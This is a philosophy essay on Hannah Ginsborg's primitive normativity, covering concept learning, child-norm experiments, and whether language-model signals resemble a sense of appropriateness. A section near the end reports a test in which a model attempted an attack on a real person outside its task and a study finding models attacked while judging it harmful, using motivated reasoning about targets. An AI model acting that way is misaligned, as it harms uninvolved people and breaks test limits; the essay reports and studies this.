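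Non-reductionists may also be able to adopt primitive normativity, the part of Ginsborg's account that seems most distinctively hers. Tim Thornton distinguishes two ways to understand it. Either the child has no conception of a rule at all, or she has a *local* conception, which she can express only by pointing to examples in front of her, as if to say "go on like this". Thornton prefers the local conception and thinks it helps non-reductionists, since a child could then grasp a rule in a limited way before she can put it into words.

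Ginsborg has good reason to refuse this help. "Go on like this" is very close to "do the same as before", and she has argued that a child who relied on that rule would face the sceptic's question about what she meant by "same". A child who relies on no rule avoids that question, but she then has to grasp what green things have in common using only her training, her natural tendencies and her sense that each response fits.

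## How would a child get from a sense of appropriateness to a concept?

Children seem to acquire some concepts by practising. They sort, count and name things, and eventually grasp what the green things have in common. Ginsborg starts her second argument for primitive normativity from this observation, without mentioning the sceptic. She uses it against both rival descriptions of the counting child. Sorting can't teach the concept green if it requires that concept, and it wouldn't lead to the concept if it were only a parrot's skill. So a child who is learning must be doing something in between, and Ginsborg suggests that the child sees the green things as belonging together.

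The claim that sorting can't teach a concept it requires assumes that having a concept is all or nothing. A pianist learns a sonata by playing it badly, and nobody thinks she needs a third ability between being unable to play it and being able to. A non-reductionist can likewise say that a beginner has a poor grasp of green, which sorting improves. McDowell describes learning a first language with Wittgenstein's phrase "light dawns gradually over the whole". This is sensible, but it doesn't explain the steps between lacking a concept and grasping it well. A non-reductionist who tries to explain those steps also risks explaining meaning in more basic terms, which he says nobody can do.

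The comparison with the parrot raises the question of what the sense of appropriateness contributes to learning on Ginsborg's own view. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, natural tendencies fully explain the child's responses, so the attitude can't speed up or steer her learning. It can only affect what her learning amounts to. By Ginsborg's undemanding definition, a child who sorts green things reliably and with this attitude already has the concept green, with no further step to take. The argument is therefore more about what it is to have a concept than about how children acquire one.

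That is a reasonable claim about green, since there isn't much more to the concept than telling which things are green. It is less convincing about numbers. Ginsborg mentions in a footnote that learning to recite the numerals is distinct from understanding what they mean, and apparently comes first to some extent. She sets this complication aside, but it matters here. A child who reliably recites "2, 4, 6, 8" and takes each numeral to fit would count as grasping the add-two rule, even if she didn't know that 42 is more than 40. Nobody would say a child was adding if she had learned to recite every second letter of the alphabet, yet she would be doing much the same thing, and both children would still have to learn the interesting part of adding.

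### From "this fits" to "that is wrong"

Verheggen agrees with Ginsborg that normative attitudes are essential to meaning, but she argued in 2015 that Ginsborg has picked the wrong ones. Her main objection is that Ginsborg doesn't explain what makes it possible for words to have conditions of correct application. Someone who understands "green" knows that it can be applied correctly or incorrectly, and grasps a proposition when she uses it, for example that this lime is green. The sense of appropriateness involves neither, and Verheggen asks how a child gets from that sense to understanding. She adds that Ginsborg merely asserts that a speaker has the sense of appropriateness and a parrot doesn't, which comes close to saying that only the speaker understands because only she is able to.

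Ginsborg's explanation of why *we* may call a child's answer a mistake doesn't give the child herself any idea of a mistake. Her remark that the counting child could regard another child's "43" as a mistake, if she assumed that he too was disposed to regard "42" as appropriate, suggests how she might get one. This assumption doesn't mention a rule, but it requires her to think about what somebody else finds appropriate, and a child who can do that can presumably think about herself in the same way. If she finds a blue spoon in her green box, she can then see that she put in something she would normally leave out.

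This gives Ginsborg the beginnings of an answer about mistakes, which she doesn't develop, but it doesn't help explain how a child comes to think propositions. A child who can think that the lime is green can also deny it, wonder whether it is true, or conclude that the lime isn't ripe enough to be yellow. Taking the sound "green" to fit what is in front of her gives her nothing to deny or reason from.

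Verheggen proposes that the attitudes must be semantic from the start. On her view, a speaker has to be aware that her words have conditions of correct application, and words have such conditions only where speakers have this awareness. The speaker needn't be able to say what the conditions are on a given occasion, or know whether the world meets them. This makes the proposal easier to believe of a small child than it first sounds. And because the attitudes are already semantic, the child doesn't have to get from "this fits" to "this is correct".

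But Verheggen then faces the question that Ginsborg's learning argument raises. A child who is sorting toys before she can speak presumably doesn't yet have this awareness, so how does practice help her to get it? Verheggen could decline to answer, because she denies that we explain someone's grasp of a word's meaning by explaining how their uses of the word came to be related to one another and to things in the world. If she is right, the origin of the awareness may be a matter for psychologists. A theory that also explained learning would be better, other things being equal, but Ginsborg can claim this advantage only for the part of learning that she explains.

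### "Go on like this"

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, thought that concept learning was impossible. Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, sets out his argument in four steps:

1. Learning a concept is a rational process, unlike acquiring one by swallowing a pill or being hit on the head.
2. The only plausible rational process is to form a hypothesis and test it.
3. To learn the concept green in this way, a child would have to test the hypothesis that it applies to all and only green things, and she can't entertain this hypothesis without the concept green.
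4. So nobody can learn a concept.

Fodor's third step resembles Ginsborg's point that a child can't learn the concept green by sorting if sorting requires that concept. Ginsborg would presumably reject the second step, since a child who follows an adult's example isn't testing a hypothesis. But then Ginsborg has to explain what makes following the example rational, given that the parrot also responds to training. Thornton thinks the answer depends on whether the child has no conception of what she is doing or a local one, which she can express only through examples.

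Thornton finds some support for each view in Ginsborg's own words. She says that the counting child may have no idea what her steps have in common, but also that the child may insist that "42" fits what she was doing before, which suggests that she does have some idea. Thornton thinks that Ginsborg holds the "no conception" view and needs it to answer the sceptic, but he rejects it. If the child has no idea what she is trying to do, she can't fail to do it, and it is hard to see how she differs from a creature whose behaviour merely happens to accord with a rule. Julia Tanney is less worried by this. She imagines someone who solves a Rubik's Cube without training or any conception of the rules, and says that contest judges would still give her the prize. That seems right, but Ginsborg wants to say more about the child than that she got the right result.

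Ginsborg can reply that the child isn't blind, because she takes "42" to be appropriate. Thornton responds by turning Ginsborg's own argument about sameness against her. A child who sees "42" as fitting must also understand that she is supposed to say what fits, since in a game of finding the odd one out, the right pick could be a spotted dog among cats. This objection works against words like "fits" and "belongs" if they describe a kind of resemblance, but not against "appropriate", because to take a response to be appropriate is already to take it to be called for, whether or not it resembles what came before. However, Ginsborg uses "fits" and "belongs" to make the attitude recognisable, and it is harder to recognise without them.

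A local conception gives the child more to work with, although Thornton allows that it may cover only some of the cases the adult concept covers. A child who sorts brightly coloured toys may be baffled by very dark greens or clear green glass. When she hears adults use "green", she can test the hypothesis that their word expresses what she was already doing, or something that extends or refines it. She doesn't need the adult concept to consider this hypothesis, so Fodor's circle doesn't arise.

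This is a more informative picture of learning than Ginsborg's, but Thornton acknowledges that a child with a local conception already has a concept of a limited kind. His account explains how she gets from limited concepts to fuller ones, but not how she gets the limited ones. A sceptic can also ask which local conception she has, so anyone who adopts his account needs another answer to Kripke, such as McDowell's.

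### Children who correct a puppet

Psychologists have tried to find out when children start to think there is a right way to do something. Copying an adult isn't enough to show this, because a child may copy what people usually do without thinking they ought to do it.

To test whether children object to an action because it is a mistake in a game or simply because they dislike it, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught children invented games. In one, called "daxing", an adult used a bat to push a block along a Styrofoam board until it fell into a gutter. She also got the block into the gutter by tilting the board, but treated this as an accidental mistake. A hand puppet, Max, then announced that he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control condition, the adult presented both actions as equally good options and named no game, and Max said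 only that he was going to show the child something. He then tilted the board in the same way, so a child who simply disliked tilting should have objected just as much in both conditions.

The researchers tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds, and each child saw two tasks of each kind. They distinguished protests in normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", from commands such as "Take the stick!" The three-year-olds, but not the two-year-olds, protested in normative language significantly more often when Max was making a mistake. When the researchers also counted commands, children objected more to the mistakes, and this difference did not depend significantly on age.

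In another experiment, 24 other three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks. Max then said either that he would join the game or that he would rather build, and in both cases he built. The children protested significantly more when he had said he was playing. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, varied the location instead of the announcement, so that the same act was a mistake in one place and appropriate in another. Three-year-olds were sensitive to this difference too.

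These experiments are well designed, and they make it hard to maintain that three-year-olds only notice what is usual. But they are not evidence of the attitude Ginsborg describes. Her sense of appropriateness needn't include the thought that anyone else is mistaken, whereas a child who tells Max that it doesn't go like this plainly thinks he is. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) call this understanding of norms "agent-neutral", because children apply the norm to others as well as themselves. In the daxing game, the adult had also just shown the children which action was daxing and which was a mistake, so they may have been applying a rule they had just learned.

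In other experiments, nobody told the children how an action should go. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, young three-year-olds who saw new actions still inferred that there was a right way to do them, and the only cue they used was whether the adult acted as though the action was familiar. In 2016, Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello found that three-year-olds infer norms even where adults see none, and insist that other people follow them, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Children overeagerly seeking social rules*.

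The 2016 finding comes closest to what Ginsborg imagines, since the children got from an example to an "ought" without anyone giving them a rule. But they may have supposed there was a rule that other people knew. The cue in the earlier experiment supports this, because an adult who treats an action as familiar suggests that it is an established practice. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* also reports that three-year-olds enforce moral rules on everyone but conventional rules only on members of their own group. If an action simply failed to fit, it would fail to fit whoever did it. Ginsborg could reply that children protest only when they assume the other person is playing the same game, and that they assume this only about their own group, but a social rule explains the pattern more directly.

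Some researchers doubt that protest shows an understanding of norms. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) report that children consistently protested more at violations in follow-up studies of games, pretend play, tool use and property. But they argue that a child might protest because Max is disobeying the adult, because he seems to need help, or because he says one thing and does another. They think all three explanations could account for the original daxing experiment, and that the experiment with two locations rules out only the last.

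In a later study, *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children aged three and a half chose items for a pretend tea party and then heard someone endorse different ones. They gave up their own choices more often when the speaker presented the alternative as a convention than when she presented it as a personal preference. It made no difference whether the speaker was an adult or a child, so authority can't be the whole explanation. But the children conformed to the convention only 28 per cent of the time. The speaker also described the convention as what the group "always" does, so the result doesn't show whether the children were responding to what ought to happen or to what usually happens.

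The experimenters have a good reason not to look for an attitude as minimal as the one Ginsborg describes. Brandl and colleagues point out that if a child counted as understanding norms whenever some behaviour struck her as inappropriate, merely disliking the behaviour might be enough, and the test would become trivial. Two-year-olds who tell Max to take the stick, without saying that he is doing it wrong, may be at Ginsborg's stage, where a child senses that something doesn't fit but doesn't yet think of it as a mistake. Alternatively, they may lack the words to say that he is wrong, or may simply prefer the stick.

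Evidence from infants is no easier to interpret. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds and found that they were surprised when a group disapproved of someone who behaved like the others, or approved of someone who behaved differently. So children connect conformity with approval well before they correct anybody. This fits Ginsborg's view no better than it fits the view that the counting child is merely pleased at the prospect of an adult's approval.

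### Speakers who can explain themselves

Ginsborg's account is most convincing for speakers who can't say why a word applies. A small child who calls a lime "green" can't define the word or justify using it, so it is natural to look for her understanding in how she responds and in her sense that the response fits. Older speakers can often give a definition or justification, and it isn't clear that their understanding depends on the same things as the child's.

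A student who has learned what "prime" means applies the word to 97 because she has checked that only 1 and 97 divide it. She needn't feel that 97 belongs with 2, 3, 5 and 7 in the way that 42 belongs after 40 when counting by twos. 91 looks prime to many people, but the student will withhold the word once she notices that 91 is 7 times 13. The definition determines what she takes to be correct, even when it conflicts with what seems to fit.

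Ginsborg could set "prime" aside, as she does with signs whose meaning someone has stipulated, because the student learned it from a definition. But people also learn to explain words they first picked up by example. Suppose a woman learned as a child to count by twos by ear and later learned to add. After an illness she no longer has any sense that "42" comes after "40", but she can still work it out by adding two. Surely she hasn't lost the add-two rule. If so, a speaker can grasp the rule without taking each step to be primitively appropriate.

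Ginsborg's best reply is that the woman still relies on primitive attitudes elsewhere. The woman has to understand "two" and "add" to apply the rule, and on Ginsborg's view all justification by rules depends at some point on taking particular responses to be appropriate. This reply is consistent with the rest of the account, but it changes the definition, because what the woman means by an expression would then depend on her attitude to her uses of other expressions rather than on whether she takes each use of that expression to be appropriate.

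Explanations can also distinguish meanings that Ginsborg's two conditions don't. Suppose two people apply the same new word to triangles. One explains it by saying the figure has three sides, and the other by saying it has three angles. Since every triangle has both, they are disposed to apply the word to the same figures, and each takes every use to be appropriate. Yet they seem to mean different things by it. Ginsborg might also count their dispositions to explain the word as part of what they mean, but then the meaning of one word again depends on how a speaker uses other words.

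The same doubt applies to a child who sorts triangles but can't explain what she is doing. Her dispositions and her sense of appropriateness don't settle whether she is sorting by sides or by angles. Most plausibly, her concept is not yet definite enough to distinguish the two. That fits Thornton's picture of a limited conception that language later refines, but it means that Ginsborg's two conditions describe an early stage of understanding a word and leave out part of what an adult means by it.

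## Which signals in a trained model resemble a sense of appropriateness?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will reliably answer "125" when asked for 68 + 57, so it seems to have the disposition that Ginsborg requires of someone who means addition. But she also requires the speaker to take each answer to be appropriate, and her automaton that responds to "Slab" has the relevant disposition without this attitude. To credit a model with something like the attitude, one has to point to something in the model or its training that evaluates its answers.

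There are four obvious candidates:

- the probability the model assigns to each next word
- the score a separate network gives an answer after learning from people's preferences
- the reward implied by the way training has changed the model's probabilities
- the model's own judgement of an answer it has given

All four signals rank possible responses to an input without requiring anyone to write down a rule the response must satisfy, but they measure quite different things.

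### How likely the next word is

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose that after "68 + 57 =" the only possible tokens were "125", "115" and "5", with scores of 9, 6 and 2. Their probabilities would be about 0.952, 0.047 and 0.001. The program picks a token, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process. We get the probability of a longer answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If a model writes 125 one digit at a time, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.90.

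Engineers first train a model on a large amount of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside it) so that the tokens that came next in the text become more probable. A token's probability therefore measures how well it fits what usually follows text of that kind. The most probable continuation is often the right answer, because people who write "68 + 57 =" mostly go on to write "125". But if the text is a story about a pupil who never carries when adding, a good model will make "115" the most probable continuation.

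Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), a group based largely at Google DeepMind, propose that human appropriateness works in a similar way. On their theory, people act by completing patterns, as language models do. In effect, a person asks what someone like her does in a situation like this one. If they are right, token probability is much more like the human attitude than it seems.

However, the token probabilities that produce an answer can't also give the model grounds for thinking that answer wrong. As Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) point out in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a model that always picks the most probable token is by definition most confident in the token it picked.

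### What people would prefer

After the first stage of training, companies usually train their models further on people's judgements. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, r. Paul Christiano and colleagues made the method well known in 2017, when they used it to train simulated robots and game-playing programs.

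The reward model's scores are related to the raters' choices by the logistic function:

chance that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is about 0.82. Chess ratings convert a difference in points into a chance of winning in the same way. Training adjusts the network so that the choices raters actually made become more probable under this formula. If a rater picked B, the predicted chance of that choice was only 0.18, and training would push the two scores closer together or reverse their order.

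Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82, so we can't tell from a score of 2.0 alone whether an answer is good or bad. The reward model therefore gives a preference signal, an estimate of how strongly people would prefer one answer to another. It has no threshold above which an answer counts as fitting the question.

The signal also depends on who the raters were. If they liked confident answers, such answers get high scores. The raters somewhat resemble Ginsborg's counting child, since a person can often tell which of two replies is better without being able to explain why. But companies usually give raters written guidelines, so some of the raters' choices rest on rules.

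The reward model is a separate network from the one that talks to users. Engineers use its scores to train the language model, so that answers with high scores become more probable. The reward model normally isn't run when the chatbot later answers a question, so it affects the answer only through the weights it helped to change.

### Preference without a separate scorer

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that engineers can train a language model directly on raters' choices, without a reward model. Their method is called direct preference optimisation.

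The method relies on a fact about ordinary training with a reward model. Engineers don't simply maximise the reward, because the model would drift into strange text that happens to score well. They also penalise it for departing from its earlier version, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible result of this compromise has a simple form:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

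Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the answers to a given prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

reward = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the prompt

We can therefore use the formula in reverse and treat any change in a model's probabilities as the result of some reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the probability of an answer from 0.01 to 0.04. The ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.39, so the implied reward is 0.1 × 1.39, or about 0.14, plus the constant. The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt.

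Suppose that a rival answer's probability fell from 0.02 to 0.01, so that its implied reward is about −0.07. The two rewards then differ by 0.21, which the logistic function converts to a 0.55 chance that a rater prefers the first answer. This training method adjusts the language model until chances like this one match what raters chose. To reach the 0.82 of the earlier example, the ratio of the first answer's probability to its rival's would have to grow by a factor of about 3.3 million. Over an answer of a hundred tokens, that is an average gain of only about 16 per cent per token.

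The implied reward measures whether training on preferences has made an answer more or less probable, not how inclined the model now is to write it. An answer that falls from 0.40 to 0.30 has a negative implied reward, though it is still far more probable than one that rises from 0.01 to 0.04, which has a positive implied reward.

But the finished model doesn't store this ratio, and computing it requires both the old and new versions of the model. Training also never fits the raters' choices perfectly, so the implied reward matches them only approximately.

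### What the model makes of its own answer

The remaining candidate is closest to what we ordinarily mean by evaluating a response. We can ask a model how confident it is in an answer, or whether the answer was right. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe can be trained to predict, for example, whether an answer is wrong.

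Kumaran and colleagues tested whether such evaluations are more than token probability in another form. They compare the evaluations to recognition, as opposed to recall. A person who cannot recall a capital city may name the wrong one and then recognise that it is wrong. To do so, she needs a way of evaluating her answer that is partly independent of the process that produced it.

In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence in each answer. It got 75.5 per cent right. When it was then shown its own answers and asked whether each was correct, it confirmed 98 per cent of its right answers, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it gave a different one 97 per cent of the time, and its second attempts raised its overall score to 79.2 per cent.

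The researchers measured how well different signals predicted which answers the model would confirm, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among the wrong answers, token probability scored 0.48, stated confidence 0.74, and a probe 0.96. The probe read the activations at the line break immediately after the answer, which the model processes before it reaches the instruction to check. These activations also seem to help the model detect errors. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer inside the network, restoring them brought back the model's ability to do so.

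This is good evidence that a model's evaluation of its answer can differ from its inclination to give that answer. The model still approved two thirds of its mistakes, though. It was less likely to approve answers the researchers gave it that it had not produced itself.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied three-digit additions such as 327 + 471 in a much smaller model. They trained probes on the activations at the equals sign, before the model began its answer. The probes predicted whether the first digit of the answer would be right with over 90 per cent accuracy, on a set of sums where guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. Other probes could usually identify the first digit of the true sum even when the model was about to write the wrong one.

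The two numbers to be added were readable in the network's early layers, but their sum became readable only in much later ones. So the probes relied on something the model had computed in between, rather than doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues think this was partial and noisy information about the result.

Sun and colleagues' model wrote the wrong digit even though a probe could extract the information. The probe shows only that a researcher can extract it, which does not establish that the model resembles Ginsborg's speaker, who writes "115" although she is disposed to regard "125" as the fitting answer.

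Internal signals don't always add much to what you can learn by asking the model directly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares them with the probability that a model assigns to "true" when asked about an answer. For Qwen2-7B, the two did about equally well at spotting wrong answers on three standard question sets, scoring between 0.91 and 0.97. On questions that play on popular misconceptions, the internal signal scored 0.93 and the probability of "true" scored 0.48. In those cases the model confidently asserts the misconception, so asking it again only produces the same mistake.

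### What the model prefers

Right and wrong answers to trivia questions are a narrow test, because an answer can be true and still be out of place. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader kind of evaluation. They repeatedly had a model choose which of two tasks to carry out, then used its choices to calculate a score for each task. Reward models get their scores in a similar way, but from a rater's choices rather than the model's own.

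The researchers then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The direction the probe learned also influenced Gemma's choices. When the researchers pushed the activations for one task along this direction and those for the other task the opposite way, the chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.99, depending on which way they pushed. Pushing along a random direction had no effect.

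Gilg and colleagues call this an evaluative representation, meaning one that tracks how favourable something is to the model in its current context, rather than its descriptive properties. For an ice cream, being good is evaluative and being cold is descriptive. Their best evidence is that the signal changed when the model's role did. When Gemma was in its default role as a helpful assistant, a probe on its activations scored harmful responses lower than harmless ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the order reversed for the same responses. The order did not reverse for a probe built on a separate program that only encodes the content of the text.

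A trained model has something like a standing measure of what it favours, but the measure belongs to whichever character the model is playing. The measure also helps to cause the model's choices, whereas on Ginsborg's account the sense of appropriateness accompanies a response without guiding it.

### Can a model tell that a response was its own?

Ginsborg's counting child shows her attitude most clearly when someone asks whether she shouldn't have said "43". In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) similarly challenged Claude models made by Anthropic, where he works. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the reply himself with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 normally replied that it was an accident.

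In another version, Lindsey planted the concept of bread in the model's activations while it processed the text before the word "bread". The model then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Planting the concept after the word had no such effect. Lindsey concludes that the model draws on its earlier activations as well as the text when it judges whether a reply was its own.

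He also calls such abilities "highly unreliable". When he told Opus 4.1 that he might plant a concept and asked it to report any it noticed, it succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, but it never reported one when he had planted nothing.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that experiments of this kind show introspection. They argue that a proper test must require access to internal states, so that cues in the input aren't enough to pass it. They found that models asked to detect tampering with their activations couldn't reliably distinguish it from manipulation of the text they were given. The models may notice only that something is odd. This criticism applies directly to the task of reporting planted concepts, but less clearly to the "bread" experiment, where the planted concept made the odd word seem normal.

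A result about grammar is harder to reconcile with the comparison to Ginsborg. If a model's verdicts expressed its own sense of which words fit, we would expect them to match the probabilities it assigns to those words better than they match other models' probabilities. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking models whether sentences were grammatical, and found no such advantage. But the survey also reports that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, and it describes the evidence as mixed.

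### When judgement and action come apart

A model's judgment of an action can also have little influence on whether it performs the action. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real person unconnected to the test. No harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). The model had described its target as a simulated character, so AISI's researchers wanted to know whether it would have stopped if it had known the person was real.

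Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation with no access to the real internet. On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue its task from the edited summary or gave it the same summary and asked it directly about the target.

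After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. With all 16 edits in place, it still went ahead with the attack in every observed run. With a section added to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested, from two companies, frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that doing so would cause harm.

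The questions and the attacks took place in separate runs, so these results don't show a model judging an action harmful while performing it. The models may have made no such judgement while they were working. Their written reasoning gives some support to this, since depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

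When Mythos 5 did consider whether its target was real, it often gave bad reasons for concluding that the target was simulated. For example, it treated signs that a person used AI tools as evidence that the person was an AI. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, and every one they observed in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", but acknowledge that they had to rely on the models' own words and that all their cases come from cybersecurity tasks.

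## Could a trained model's signals count as a sense of appropriateness?

Ginsborg's account is about people. In the works discussed so far, neither she nor her critics apply it to AI, so the test below extrapolates from what she writes about children, parrots and automata. On her account, a speaker's sense of appropriateness meets four conditions:

- It is about her own response, in the circumstances in which she gives it.
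- It does not rest on a rule that she already grasps.
- It is her own attitude, not a state of some mechanism inside her that she cannot consult.
- It is more than her tendency to respond, since the automaton that brings slabs has such a tendency too.

A signal in a machine cannot easily meet all four. If the signal is part of what produces the answers, we can't easily distinguish it from the tendency to produce them. If it comes from somewhere else, it is unclear why the signal should count as the model's own attitude.

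### Likelihoods, scores and absorbed preferences

A token's probability is hardly more than the tendency to produce that token. If a model assigns "125" a probability of 0.95, the program will nearly always pick "125". An engineer could fit the automaton with a dial that shows how likely it is to fetch a slab, but nobody would take the dial as evidence that the automaton understood "Slab".

A reward model's scores do differ from the language model's tendency to respond, but they come from a separate network. Suppose the builder hires an overseer to mark the automaton out of ten for every stone it brings. Even if the overseer is an excellent judge who can't state any rule he goes by, his marks express his attitude to the automaton's behaviour and don't give the automaton an attitude of its own.

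If we joined the two networks and treated them as a single speaker, the reward model's score would become part of the pair's tendency to respond. The language model would write several answers, the reward model would score them, and the user would see only the one with the highest score, so the score would help determine which answer the pair gives.

The scores are also the wrong kind of evaluation. When the counting child takes "42" to be appropriate, she takes "43" not to be. A reward model can rank any two answers, even two nonsensical ones, but there is no score above which an answer counts as appropriate.

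Direct preference optimisation builds the raters' preferences into the language model's own probabilities. An answer's implied reward measures how far this training changed the probability of that answer, so it may look like a preference the model has in addition to its tendency to give that answer.

But the difference lies entirely in the model's past. Suppose two teams start from different models and happen to end up with exactly the same weights. Both finished models give a certain answer with a probability of 0.04, which has risen from 0.01 for one team and fallen from 0.10 for the other. The implied rewards differ, but since the finished models are identical, if one now takes the answer to be appropriate, so does the other.

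Philosophers who think that what a state represents depends on its history could resist this conclusion. But Ginsborg describes an attitude that a speaker takes as she responds, and it would be odd if two speakers who were alike in every present respect differed in whether "125" struck them as fitting. Training leaves the finished model with only a stronger or weaker tendency to write the answer. Ginsborg similarly complains that the dispositionalist can't separate the assistant's taking "Slab" to be correct from his saying it.

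### The model's verdict on its own answer

A model's judgement of its own answer is a stronger candidate for a sense of appropriateness. In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiment, token probability was no better than chance at predicting which wrong answers the model would confirm. So the judgement reflected more than the model's tendency to give an answer. A system that can evaluate its answers in this way has something that Ginsborg's automaton lacks.

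But the experiment was about truth. A person who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is wrong about geography, not about language. She means Sydney by "Sydney" and can take the word to fit the city she has in mind. An answer can be true or false only if its words already mean something, whereas the sense of appropriateness is supposed to help explain how words come to mean anything.

Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" comes closer to what Ginsborg describes. The model's verdict on whether a word belonged in its reply depended partly on its own earlier activations, so it was a verdict on the model's own response and not only on text that anyone might have written.

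It is harder to show that such verdicts don't rest on rules. The counting child may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", whereas a chatbot's training text contains many explanations of addition, and the chatbot will probably cite one if a user challenges its "42". The chatbot's verdict may still not rest on the rule, since Ginsborg thinks that an adult who knows the add-two rule can also take "42" simply to fit. But children are plausible examples of taking an answer to fit without knowing the rule, and it is hard to find a clear example of this in a chatbot.

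We also need to know whether the verdict accompanies the answer. Ginsborg requires only a potential awareness, so it doesn't matter that a model seldom assesses an answer unless someone asks, but it does matter whether the verdict it would give agrees with what it does. In the simulations that followed the AISI incident, Claude Mythos 5 often carried out attacks that it called harmful when researchers asked about them in separate runs. Harming someone differs from misusing a word, and people also do things they judge to be wrong. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a verdict we get by asking was present, even potentially, while the model was working.

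The requirement that the attitude belong to the subject is the hardest to apply, because it isn't clear whether the subject is the network, a single conversation, or the character the model is playing; it could be any of these. Gilg and colleagues' probe ranked the same responses in the opposite order when a prompt gave the model an evil role, which suggests that the model's preferences belong to the character.

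Even if we choose the character, we have to separate what it is aware of from what merely happens in the network. A probe doesn't do this, because a neuroscientist might also find a subpersonal add-two rule in a child's brain. Kumaran and colleagues have better evidence. When they restored certain activations, the model could detect its errors again, so the information affects what the model writes about its answers and isn't just something a researcher can extract.

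A model that checks its answers would probably not satisfy Ginsborg, since she doubts that dispositions to correct oneself could amount to understanding if simpler dispositions don't. By her standard, such a model is only a more elaborate automaton. I think this standard is too strict to be useful as a test, because everything an observer could record about a child is also a response or the state of some mechanism.

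### Does the preference come before the tendency?

Ginsborg's child takes "42" to be appropriate because her nature leads her to say it. In preference training, by contrast, raters first prefer one answer to another, and training then gives the model a tendency to answer the way they prefer. If they had consistently preferred "43", the model would have learned to write "43".

This reversal suggests that we should compare the raters' preferences to the encouragement and correction a child gets from adults, not to her own sense that "42" fits. That sense comes after the adults have trained her, and she can keep it when an adult suggests "43".

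A verdict that the model reaches after answering comes at the right point in the order for Ginsborg's account. Some of the trivia results also fit her idea that what we are led to say is what strikes us as right. The model confirmed most of its own wrong answers and was less likely to approve answers it had not produced. But those answers may also have been less plausible, so this is only weak support.

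A deeper difference is in how the attitude arises. In *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, Ginsborg holds that the sense of appropriateness is already present in the way children sort things, and that language training draws on it rather than creating it. The builder's assistant gets used to hearing "Slab" in connection with slabs, and the awareness that goes with his sorting "attaches itself" to what he does with the sound.

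A language model does no sorting before it is trained on words. Its weights start as random numbers, and engineers then adjust them to predict text. If a trained model has a sense of appropriateness, training must have produced that attitude rather than just linked an existing one to words. Ginsborg doesn't explain how anything could come to have the attitude, so her account neither predicts nor rules out that training could produce it.

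### Is the evidence any different for a child?

Training by feedback is not a good reason to deny that a model could have the attitude. Correction also shapes the counting child, and Ginsborg explains the child's answers in the same way as a parrot's. If the child's attitude can be her own despite this history, then a model's attitude could be its own even though raters helped to shape it. Engineers could in principle explain every answer by calculations in the network, but this does not rule out the attitude either, because Ginsborg accepts that a subpersonal mechanism may explain why the child says "42".

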